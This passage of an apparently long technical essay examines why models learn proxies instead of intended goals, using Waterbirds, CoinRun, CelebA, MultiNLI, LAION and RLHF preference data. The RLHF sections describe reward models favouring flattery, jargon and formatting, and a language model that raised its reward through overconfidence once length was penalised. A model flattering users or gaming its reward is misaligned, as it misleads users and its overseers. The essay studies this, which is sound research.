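m = 2 ln(2N/q) / Δ²,

where N is the number of heads, q is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 50 percentage points and a 5% chance of a mistake, 36 labels are enough. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, because the labels only have to decide between a few finished candidates.

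Having a good candidate network matters more than having labels to choose one. When the researchers trained two networks independently on the stripped Waterbirds set and used labels to pick the better one, it reached only 36.0% worst-group accuracy. Different seeds produced different preferences in the maze, where red and green were about equally easy to learn, but the preference for the background in Waterbirds is apparently too strong for a new seed to change.

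In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) describe a related method called D-BAT, which trains the models one after another. The first is trained normally, and the second is trained to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled examples from outside the training data. They prove, for a simplified case with two equally predictive features, that if the first model uses only one feature and the outside data contains the features in other combinations, the second model will use only the other feature.

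In one test of D-BAT, each handwritten digit always had its own colour during training. On test images with random colours, an ordinarily trained model scored 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the better D-BAT model scored 90.2%.

D-BAT's performance depends heavily on the choice of outside data. On images that join a digit to a car or truck, it reached 73.3% when its unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails when the second model can tell the outside data from the training data more easily than it can learn a new feature. It can then disagree with the first model on the outside data without learning anything useful.

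The two methods also suit different data, which explains the pattern Benoit and colleagues found when comparing them. D-BAT rewards disagreement on every outside example, so it works best when the goal and the proxy always differ on those examples. DivDis rewards independence, which suits data where the goal and the proxy agree half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and saved images from them, but received no reward. ACE used the images to form two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using that hypothesis in place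 of a reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, while a version that pursued both hypotheses at once, without a human choice, got it in 65.42%.

The paper presents this as solving the CoinRun problem, which overstates the result because the agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins, but it clearly improves on 59.13%. The improvement depended on levels from outside the training distribution, and the higher score also required one bit of information about what people wanted.

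In all three methods, the unlabelled examples show where the hypotheses differ, but not which one is right. For example, two heads make different predictions for a photograph of a gull in a forest, and the label "waterbird" shows which head is correct. Together, the photograph and its label form the kind of contradicting example that the training set lacked.

### Fifty relevant images

If a network relies on a proxy because no training example contradicts it, adding a few contradicting examples should reduce that reliance more than adding the same number of ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on normal images, then continued training with a faint square in the corner of every automobile picture. To measure reliance on the square, they added it to 9,000 test images from the other classes and recorded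 the share for which the network's answer changed. This share, the shortcut sensitivity, rose from 0.012 before training with the squares to 0.335 after.

They then trained the network further with a small number of added images. About half of the relevant counterexamples were correctly labeled pictures of other things with the square added, and the rest were automobiles without it. One control used the same images without the squares, and another used randomly chosen images. The table shows how much each set reduced the network's sensitivity to the shortcut.

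| Images added | Relevant counterexamples | Same images, no squares | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

Fifty relevant counterexamples reduced the sensitivity from 0.335 to about 0.10, while the controls reduced it to about 0.25. Accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5% with the counterexamples.

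Going from 10 to 200 relevant counterexamples doubled the reduction, but using twenty times as many control images made no difference. The modest improvement in the controls therefore probably came from something other than the number of added images, such as the 5,000 other pictures that the network trained on in every pass. The matched set also included automobiles without squares, which contradict the rule that automobiles have them, so the controls were not purely more of the same data.

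The same paper reports a simulated scientific search in which a model had wrongly ranked one region of possibilities above another after 332 observations. Adding up to ten observations at random locations didn't correct the ranking in any of 19 runs, while adding five from the neglected region corrected it in all of them. Random sampling would eventually reach the neglected region, so the proxy is imperfect, but ten random points were far too few. In both experiments the researchers already knew what the mistake was and could choose data to correct it, which is often hard in practice.

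### Indirect effects of more data

One could object that real networks differ from the idealised learner in the Bayesian calculation, for which examples that fit both rules leave the odds unchanged. More data from the same distribution might change which features a network forms or how capable an agent becomes, and so which rule it ends up with.

The order of the training data can change what a model later learns, even though reordering a dataset adds no evidence. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), researchers trained 278 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. The models reached a similar loss, but after the same further training on a new task they generalised very differently. The researchers then combined the starting weights of each of ten models with the data orders of the other nine.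 A model's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with another order, or how well its order would do with other starting weights.

A further 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end might well make some agents go for the coin. Both CoinRun studies used a single training size for this condition, so their results don't rule this out. But a team that wanted an agent to run to the right-hand wall, and didn't care about coins, could use exactly the same levels and rewards. If adding levels made agents more likely to pursue the coin, that would help a team that wanted the coin and harm this one, and the levels wouldn't show which goal was intended. Any such effect depends on the network and the training method, and designers can't count on it to favour the goal they want.

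Greater capability has the same limitation. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained on too little variety tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail in new levels. Training on more levels gives them general skills, which are the first precondition for goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports agents that did well on ordinary levels and were still capable enough to pursue the proxy in levels where the goal and the proxy required different actions. A more skilful agent may even collect more of the moved coins just because it survives longer on its way to the wall, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean its goal has improved.

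Data from a different distribution is more likely to help, because it can change a system's inductive bias. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on JFT-300M, a much larger image dataset. Average accuracy on pixelated photographs rose from 19.7% to 55.5%, and the standard deviation between copies fell from 2.4 points to 0.8. On photographs with altered contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1% to 46.2%, but the standard deviation grew from 0.8 points to 1.9, even though all 30 copies started from the same pretrained network.

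## Proxies that predict the training labels better than the goal does

More data favours the proxy when the proxy matches the labels more often than the goal does. This can happen because the inputs lack information that the goal depends on, or because labellers make systematic mistakes.

### A proxy that is right more often

Suppose we have blurred photographs of birds, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds. A classifier that looks only at the bird identifies its type correctly 90% of the time. The background matches the correct label in 95% of the photographs, as in the Waterbirds dataset. Suppose also that the classifier's errors are independent of the background mismatches, so a bird on the wrong background is no harder to recognise than any other.

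| Bird's shape indicates | Background indicates | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| right label | right label | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
| wrong label | right label | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| right label | wrong label | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| wrong label | wrong label | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

The two features indicate different labels in 14% of the photographs, and in those the label matches the background with probability 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%. The classifier with the highest average accuracy therefore always predicts the label that the background indicates. It gets 95% right, the same as a classifier that ignores the bird.

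In a thousand photographs, about 95 have labels that match the background but not the bird's shape, and about 45 have labels that match the bird's shape but not the background. In a million, the counts are about 95,000 and 45,000. The bird's shape has roughly a one-in-six chance of matching more labels than the background does in a sample of only 20, but that chance falls below one in 10,000 in a sample of 1,000. More data mostly removes the possibility that a learner prefers the goal by luck. In the crossing formula, ε is 5% and δ is 10%, so a goal that is more complex than the proxy never becomes the better explanation.

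A model that outputs probabilities would use both features. It should assign 99.4% probability to their shared answer when they agree, and 68% to the background's answer when they disagree. A test of whether the model can recognise birds would show that it has learned a lot about them. But if it were used at a zoo where the background was unrelated to the type of bird, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%, while a classifier that used only the bird would still score 90%.

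### When a proxy becomes redundant

A proxy can influence a model even when the goal predicts the labels more accurately. If the bird's shape predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the background 90%, the best classifier would follow the shape when the two conflicted, but a model that outputs probabilities would be less confident in those cases. Real photographs also vary in quality, so the background could determine the model's prediction when the bird is barely visible.

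With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training (ERM) drops the proxy only if

P(label | goal features, proxy) = P(label | goal features).

In words, someone who already knows the goal's features learns nothing more about the label from the proxy. This holds if the goal's features determine every label, or if the labels contain errors unrelated to the proxy. Suppose the photographs are sharp, but annotators flip 10% of the labels at random. The bird again matches 90% of the labels, but the background now matches only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. When the two disagree, the label matches the bird 90% of the time. The goal misfit rate is 10% both here and in the blurred photographs, so the difference depends on whether the proxy helps predict the cases the goal gets wrong.

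Even when the condition holds, a learner may still rely partly on the proxy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses labels that depend only on a core feature, such as a boat, plus random noise. A spurious feature, such as a blue background, is correlated with the core feature but gives no further information about the label once the core feature is known. The paper measures reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object, such as a truck, and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the background.

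Ordinary linear regression with enough examples has an expected covariance of zero. Adding ridge regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on the squared size of the weights, often improves predictions on new data but makes the covariance positive. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain assumptions, the λ that minimises the test loss lies in a range where the covariance is positive and still rising with λ. A developer who tunes λ on held-out data from the same distribution would therefore choose a model that relies partly on the background.

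More data does not always solve this. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the first, so the second is a proxy. With unlimited data and λ = 0.1, ridge regression gives the first feature a weight of 0.725 and the proxy a weight of 0.225, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is all on one. With λ = 0.01, the proxy's weight falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero only if the penalty is removed.

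Large networks can behave as though they had such a penalty even when nobody adds one. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network that trains only its last layer and whose width grows faster than the dataset. It makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty that contains a term proportional to d/n, where d is the size of each feature and n is the number of examples. Without an explicit penalty, doubling the data halves the hidden penalty, so in this setting more data from the same distribution should gradually weaken the proxy. They also trained full networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and these networks relied significantly on the spurious feature too, with little or no explicit regularisation.

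### Shorts, ice cream and sunshine

The alignment researchers who doubt that scale corrects wrongly learned goals base their argument on missing information. Their example is a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream on sunny days. The data records the clothes and the purchases but not the weather. The argument has five premises:

1. Developers train large models with ERM on a fixed dataset.
2. The dataset omits some of the causes of what it records, such as sunshine.
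3. Variables that accompany a missing cause, such as shorts, therefore improve the model's predictions.
4. ERM keeps whatever improves predictions on average.
5. People will use these models to choose actions, and actions can break the correlations in the data.

The models will therefore rely on correlations that fail when the models act, and more data from the same or similar distributions won't prevent this. For example, a system meant to increase ice cream sales might hand out shorts.

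According to the argument, diverse data does not solve the problem either. Suppose that 80% of people in shorts buy ice cream when it is sunny and 10% do when it isn't. In a town where it is sunny for 90% of the people in shorts, 73% of them buy ice cream. In a cloudier town where it is sunny for only 30% of them, 31% do. A model trained on equal numbers of people in shorts from both towns learns a rate of 52%, which is wrong in each town no matter how many records are in the training data. The model would need each record's town as an input, or training data with the same mix of weather as the place where it is used.

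One reply is that models can learn about causes from text. People know that the moon causes tides because they read it, not because they ran an experiment, and a large training set contains many such explanations. If so, the second premise may fail, because the weather may be missing from the purchase records but appear elsewhere in the training data. The reply is right about what models can state, since current language models can explain why shorts don't cause ice cream sales. But it doesn't settle whether models use that knowledge when they predict or act, which the argument's proponents doubt.

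Compressing more data about shorts and ice cream would make a model discard the false causal link between them only if the data includes the weather. Shorts are then redundant, and dropping them shortens the description. If the weather is missing, shorts help to predict purchases, so better compression would preserve the link. The fourth premise therefore can't be rejected on the grounds that false causal links are shallow patterns that compression removes, unless the second premise is also false. Similarly, dropping the background from the blurred bird photographs would make the labels take more bits to encode.

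A network might also infer the missing cause from its effects. Shorts, sunscreen and ice cream tend to occur together, which suggests a common cause even if no record mentions the sun. That weakens the second premise, although proponents answer that a model can't tell which inferred cause is correct without labels or experiments. The inferred weather would also be only an estimate, based partly on the shorts.

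One could also accept all five premises but deny that the conclusion follows. A model might learn the correlation for prediction and a causal model for choosing actions, just as people know that ice cream sells better when more people are wearing shorts, but don't expect shorts to increase sales. Later training could then determine which of the two guides the model's actions. The argument's proponents agree that this is the most uncertain point, and mention reinforcement learning from human preferences as one kind of training that might correct the model. But human preferences are labels too, and a proxy may predict them better than the goal does.

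### Human judgements as labels

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that it scores highly. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

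where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The intended goal is usually a more accurate or useful answer, but the labels record which answer somebody liked. If annotators like flattery, it helps to predict their choices even after accounting for quality, so the condition for dropping the proxy fails.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises two studies of flattery. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues analysed when training amplifies such a bias. The direction of the change depends on whether the model's answers before this training tended to receive higher learned rewards when they endorsed the user's view.

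The bias towards longer answers can be small in the labels. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. The bias can also reverse. The annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

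Formatting can have a larger effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a structured format such as a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

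These figures don't show how many of the choices were mistakes. A list can make an answer easier to use. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough answers with supporting evidence are naturally longer, and that users sometimes ask for them. So length is partly a feature of the goal and partly a proxy for it.

To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature. They collected 100 pairs for each of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), and three people judged each pair. Across reward models and language models used as judges, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), but a strong reward model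 was more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

We should expect even a model that has learned its labels well to exaggerate patterns in them somewhat. In the bird example, the labels match the background 95% of the time, but the most accurate classifier always follows the background. Similarly, if two answers differ only in whether they contain a list, a model that has learned to favor lists even slightly will pick the one with the list.

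Jargon seems to be a different case, because annotators favoured it slightly in the training data but liked it less in the rewritten pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because features in the training data often occur together. Jargon may accompany expertise, for example, in which case a reward model could learn to prefer jargon even though the annotators don't. Reward models' preferences differed from people's least often on structure, in about 15% of cases, so there the models seem to have learned a preference that the annotators really had.

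### More preference data

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how such biases change as the amount of data grows. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons built from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. The answer with more votes was often the longer one. Early in training, the models chose correctly in 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed roughly stable when the longer answer had won. When the shorter one had, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain required multiplying the dataset.

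The models' reliance on length and formatting also tended to fall with more data and larger networks, but it stayed higher than the correlation between style and the votes. Wang and colleagues attribute the excess to too little training or capability. That probably explains part of it, since the excess shrank, but a model that always picks the more likely answer can exaggerate a correlation at any dataset size. A model that predicted every vote perfectly would still reproduce any preference for length the voters had.

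More data helped on tests with a clear standard of correctness. For models of every size, losses fell steadily on answers that looked good but contained errors or missed the point. On tests of subjective preference, losses soon levelled off or rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' scores had come to depend less on style, while the people or AI models that labelled those tests still favoured longer, more elaborate answers. When they controlled for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't improve the results, which they leave unexplained.

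In Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), better labels helped more than extra comparisons. Training on 12 million more comparisons with unchecked labels failed to improve on a reward model trained on a small initial set. With filtered and corrected labels, performance kept improving as the dataset grew. Reversing the labels on discarded comparisons and adding them back improved the results further. Many of the discarded labels had evidently been wrong consistently enough to be useful when reversed.

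How annotators judged the answers also mattered. The initial reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. When the same annotators followed a detailed protocol on similar comparisons and checked facts and code with search engines and other tools, their labels raised it by 3.2 points.

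On a benchmark of resistance to style, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1% in the hardest condition, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Guessing would score about 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million curated comparisons scored 86.5%, and adding the reversed comparisons raised this to 93.5%. The curation changed which answers the labels favoured, so this improvement doesn't show what more data from the original distribution would have done.

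Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples that contradict the proxy by rewriting rejected answers to contain more of an unwanted feature and training reward models to prefer the original chosen answers to these rewrites. Afterward, the models disagreed with people less often about vagueness (down 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (down 17.1), but more often about structure (up from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (up from 40.6% to 44.4%). The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection. The models had preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so the new examples made them prefer both too rarely.

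Changing the reward instead of the data can replace one proxy with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, neither of which happened without the penalty. Spurious features tend to correlate with each other, so a model that can no longer raise its score through length may do so through confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also note that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

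### Labels from a weaker model

Labels can also come from another model, as in weak-to-strong training, where a stronger student model learns from a weaker teacher model's labels. Researchers use this setup to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. The student often outperforms its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines whether it still does when the data contains a proxy.

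In their setup, the teacher learns from a small set of correctly drawn but noisy labels and then labels a larger set for the student. Let ℓ be the minority group's share of the teacher's training data, u its share of the data the teacher labels, and t its share of the test data. In the simplest case, where the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the error from imbalance is proportional to (t − ℓ)² for the teacher and (u − ℓ)² for the student.

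If u equals ℓ, the student's part is zero, and with enough labels from the teacher, the student does better than the teacher. Now suppose the test data is balanced (t = 0.5), and minority examples make up 40% of the teacher's data (ℓ = 0.4) but only 10% of the student's (u = 0.1). The teacher's part is then proportional to 0.01 and the student's to 0.09. Noise in the original labels still affects the student less, but if the groups are different enough, the student does worse than the teacher overall, even with unlimited teacher labels.

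In this theory, the teacher's errors come from having a limited sample, so giving it more labels would reduce them. But collecting more judgements from a human annotator who favours flattery would not remove that bias.

The researchers tested the theory on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, with several pretrained vision models as teachers and students. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, raising the minority share of the student's images increased the student's advantage. When the teacher was trained on the original, imbalanced data, the advantage was largest when the student's images were similarly imbalanced, and it fell as they became more balanced. A photograph of a gull in a forest contradicts the background rule only if it is labeled "waterbird", but a teacher that relies on the background may label it "landbird".

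They retrained each student on the images it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident mistakes less. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and didn't require knowing which group an image belonged to. When the teacher was biased and the student's images were balanced, selecting by confidence removed a larger fraction of the minority images than of the others, which brought the student's data closer to the mix the teacher had learned from.

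## How many contradicting examples large datasets contain

Researchers have counted the contradicting examples in several standard datasets. Where nobody set the rate in advance, these examples typically make up between less than 0.1% and one or two percent of the training set. Few counts seem to exist for web-scale datasets, and audits of those datasets mostly measure how often two things appear together rather than how often a rule about them fails.

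### Labelled datasets

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted the exceptions to two rules about word overlap. In MultiNLI, the second sentence of a pair usually follows from the first if all its words also appear there. The rule fails for "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists". Quora Question Pairs (QQP) asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and two questions made of the same words usually do. An exception would be "Are all dogs smart or are some dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or are some smart?"

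*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022) gives counts for FEVER, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Most claims that contain a negation word are refuted. The other figures in the table come from Sagawa and colleagues, who used CelebA to predict whether a celebrity's hair was blond, with gender as the proxy.

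| Dataset | Training examples | Proxy | Contradicting examples | Rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | background shows type of bird | about 240 (56 of them waterbirds on land) | 5% | designers set the rate |
| CelebA | 162,770 | men are not blond | 1,387 | 0.85% | existing labels for hair and gender |
| MultiNLI (half) | 206,175 | negation means contradiction | at least 3,042 | over 1.4% | search for four words |
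| FEVER | 178,059 | negation means refuted | 2,273 | 1.3% | search for 17 words |
| MultiNLI (full) | 393,000 | full word overlap means "follows" | 727 | 0.18% | comparison of words |
| QQP | 364,000 | same words mean same question | 247 | 0.07% | comparison of words |

The negation figure for MultiNLI is a lower bound. The smallest of the six groups, sentences that follow from their premise despite containing a negation word, has 1,521 examples, so the other group that breaks the rule has at least that many.

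Waterbirds is the only dataset here whose designers chose the rate of contradicting examples. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each type of bird on the wrong background. The rates in CelebA and MultiNLI come from photographs and sentences that already existed, but even these rates are only loosely natural. For example, crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's second sentences, so its rate reflects their habits as much as English.

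Waterbirds has a contradiction rate about 74 times that of QQP, but the two datasets contain almost the same number of contradicting examples because QQP is much larger. Under Quinlan and Rivest's code, an idealised learner would replace the overlap rule only if a better one needed at most about 3,000 extra bits in QQP or 7,600 in MultiNLI. In practice the comparison is less one-sided, because the overlap rules don't cover most sentence pairs, and what the model learns from those pairs may also help with the contradicting examples.

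All these counts depend on how the researchers defined the proxy. The 727 examples in MultiNLI have complete overlap, but Tu and colleagues included any example with at least 80% overlap when they tracked such examples during training. Sagawa and colleagues searched for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and their smallest group is 0.7% of the MultiNLI training set. Chen and colleagues used a longer list that includes "not" and "only", and their smallest group is roughly 3% of the test set.

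The contradiction rate depends even more on the direction of the rule. In FEVER, 16,548 claims contain a negation word, and the rule that such claims are refuted fails for 13.7% of them, or 1.3% of the whole dataset. But a model might also treat the absence of a negation word as a sign that a claim is not refuted. That rule fails for another 27,575 claims, which raises the contradiction rate to 16.8% of the dataset. The 0.85% for CelebA counts only contradictions among men. Most of the women aren't blond, so a rule that women are blond would fail far more often.

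### Objects, words and the web

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted which objects appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Of the 3,160 possible pairs, 15.5%, such as a toaster and a giraffe, never appear together in 117,266 training images. For these pairs, a rule like "a picture with a giraffe has no toaster" looks like a perfect proxy. In the 5,000 validation images, 49.1% of the pairs never appear together, so those pairings can't be tested there.

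Chance explains few of the gaps in the training set. Gairola and colleagues calculated how often the missing pairs in their benchmark would appear in COCO if objects occurred independently. For 85% of those pairs, the expected count was at least ten, so the probability of finding none would be less than 1 in 20,000. More photographs of the same kind would therefore fill these gaps much more slowly than we would expect from the frequencies of the individual objects.

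Their measure of how usual a pairing is starts from pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which is positive if two things appear together more often than chance would predict and negative if they do so less often. They ranked each object's partners by a normalised version and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The validation set had 3,501 images that showed an object with a typical partner and no atypical one, and 389 that showed the reverse. Those 389 were also unevenly spread. Sixteen of the 80 kinds of object had no usable atypical images, and another 28 had fewer than three.

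Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated PMI for LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned web images. They kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times, which make about 236 million possible pairs. Even at this scale, many pairs should be missing by chance. Two unrelated words that each appear in 10,000 captions would appear together in an average of 0.25 captions. If each appeared in 100,000 captions, the average would be 25.

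These pairings affect the accuracy of models trained on the data. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was 14 percentage points less accurate on generated images whose main pair of concepts fell in the bottom 5% by PMI than on those in the top 5%. PMI can show that gulls and forests appear together less often than chance predicts, but it doesn't measure what share of the pictures a background rule would get wrong.

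Contradictions involving rare concepts are even scarcer. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched five image-text datasets, including LAION-400M, for 4,029 concepts taken from common tests. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. If a bird species appears in 200 of 400 million images and the background rule fails for one image in 200, we should expect only one exception for that species in the entire dataset.

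Counting anything subtler than an object is difficult. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) counts a concept as present if the caption mentions it and an image-tagging model finds it in the picture. This method works for tangible objects but not reliably for actions or visual styles, so it would miss a proxy such as the lighting of a photograph.

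Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) considered it impractical to label all the possible spurious features in web-scale training data, so in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* they started from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 questions about images wrong. The model itself classified 1,717 of these errors as caused by spurious correlations, human reviewers accepted 194 of them, and tests on generated images with and without the suspected feature confirmed 124. This method finds proxies that nobody had thought to name, but it doesn't count the training examples that contradict them.

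### What growth does to the count

If contradicting examples occur at a fixed rate, their number grows in proportion to the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues trained on only about half of MultiNLI because they wanted larger test sets. At the same rate, their group of 1,521 contradicting examples would grow to about 2,900 in the standard training set. At the rate in QQP, collecting 10,000 exceptions to the word-overlap rule would require nearly 15 million question pairs.

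Large datasets rarely grow this way, because their builders also filter them. Suppose a filter keeps a share k₁ of the contradicting examples and a share k₀ of the others. The contradiction rate then changes from ε to

ε′ = εk₁ / (εk₁ + (1 − ε)k₀).

If 1% of a million examples contradict the proxy, there are 10,000 contradicting examples. A filter that keeps 40% of these and 60% of the rest would leave 4,000 contradicting examples out of 598,000, lowering the rate to 0.67%.

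Filters of this kind are common. The builders of LAION-400M used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption and discarded pairs below a threshold. CLIP recognises objects less accurately when they appear beside things they rarely appear with, so such a filter could well remove a disproportionate share of the contradicting examples. This is an inference, because neither Qu and Xie nor *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey that describes how several of these collections were filtered, measures the effect on any contradiction rate. Cleaning can also remove a proxy entirely. The makers of Conceptual Captions, a smaller collection, replaced specific names in captions with general terms, so a model can't use the name of a place as a cue.

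Deduplication can change the rate of contradicting examples without changing the number of distinct ones. If half of the 990,000 ordinary examples are copies and none of the 10,000 contradicting ones are, removing the copies raises the rate from 1% to about 2%. Each contradicting example then has about twice the weight in the average loss. If people mostly copy the unusual pictures, as with a photograph that spreads because it is strange, deduplication lowers the rate instead.

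Synthetic data can raise the rate much further if its makers choose unusual combinations. Gairola and colleagues added 7,805 generated scenes of atypical pairs to COCO, about 6% of the enlarged set, and also pasted objects into images, favoring unlikely pairings. On scenes made of pairs that never appear together in COCO, an image classifier's score rose from 62.6 with standard training to 96.1. Pasting in randomly chosen objects was enough to raise it to 95.0. Such objects will often form unusual pairs, which probably explains most of the gain, although the researchers describe random pasting as preserving the usual pairings. The improvement was much smaller on real photographs, where the gap between typical and atypical scenes fell from 5.5 points to 4.1 with random pasting and to 3.9 with the full method.

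A larger corpus from new sources has a different distribution, so its contradiction rate may be higher or lower. Objects365, another photograph collection, has 1.7 million training images, more than 14 times as many as COCO. Of the pairs that Gairola and colleagues used for their never-seen scenes, 36.4% are missing from Objects365 too. The rest appear there, but typically less often than chance would predict. Web collections may differ from each other less than one would expect from how they were built. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the concept frequencies of four datasets ranging from 3 million to 400 million examples.

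This makes it hard to interpret comparisons between models trained on different corpora. Gairola and colleagues found that CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, was 9.5 points less accurate on objects in atypical combinations. For OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on 2 billion pairs, the drop was 11.0 points. More data evidently didn't solve the problem, but the two corpora were collected and filtered differently. Without a count of the contradicting examples in each, we can't tell whether the larger corpus had a smaller share of them or OpenCLIP learned little from the ones it had.

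### Several proxies at once

A count of contradicting examples covers only one proxy, and an example that contradicts that proxy may agree with others. Suppose photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, a blue tint and the watermark of a seabird society, while photographs of landbirds usually have none of these. Each cue is wrong in 1% of photographs. The table shows what a million correctly labelled photographs would contain on average.

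| Cues that give the wrong answer | Failures independent | Failures always together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970,299 | 990,000 |
| Exactly one | 29,403 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 297 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 10,000 |

Checking any single cue would turn up 10,000 contradictions in each dataset. If the failures always coincide, all 10,000 are evidence for the bird over every cue. If the failures are independent, only one photograph in the million contradicts all three cues, and nearly all the exceptions to one cue still agree with the other two, so a learner could fit them by relying on a different proxy.

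A learner could also combine the three cues and follow the majority. If the cues fail independently, this rule is wrong in 298 of the million photographs, a contradiction rate of 0.03%. With the earlier values of 1,000 extra bits for the goal and 20 bits per exception, the goal would overtake a proxy that fails 1% of the time after 5,000 examples, but it would need about 168,000 examples to overtake the majority rule. The true figure for the majority rule would be somewhat lower, because a rule that combines three cues is longer than a rule that uses one.

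Real cues probably fall between these cases. A photo of a gull in a forest probably lacks the blue tint as well as the water, but it may still carry the watermark. Artificial examples have the same weakness, since pasting the gull onto a forest contradicts the background rule but leaves any cue on the bird itself unchanged.

### Labelling errors in the count

Some apparent contradictions are labeling errors. Suppose a proxy fails in 0.1% of cases and annotators mislabel 1% of examples at random. In a million examples with two classes, 990 true exceptions keep their correct labels and 9,990 ordinary examples get wrong ones. The proxy therefore disagrees with the labels in 10,980 examples, and 91% of those disagreements are labeling errors. The labels also contradict the goal in 10,000 examples, so they match the goal in only 980 more examples than they match the proxy. Counting only the proxy's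 disagreements wouldn't show how small that difference is.

Chen and colleagues looked for such errors by identifying training examples that lay unusually far from the rest of their class in a model's internal representation. In FEVER, they found 24 labelling errors in a sample of 100 outliers and one in a sample of 100 other examples. In MultiNLI, they found 10 among the outliers and 4 among the other examples. One FEVER claim dated a song to 1968 and was labelled "supports", although the evidence gave the year as 1998.

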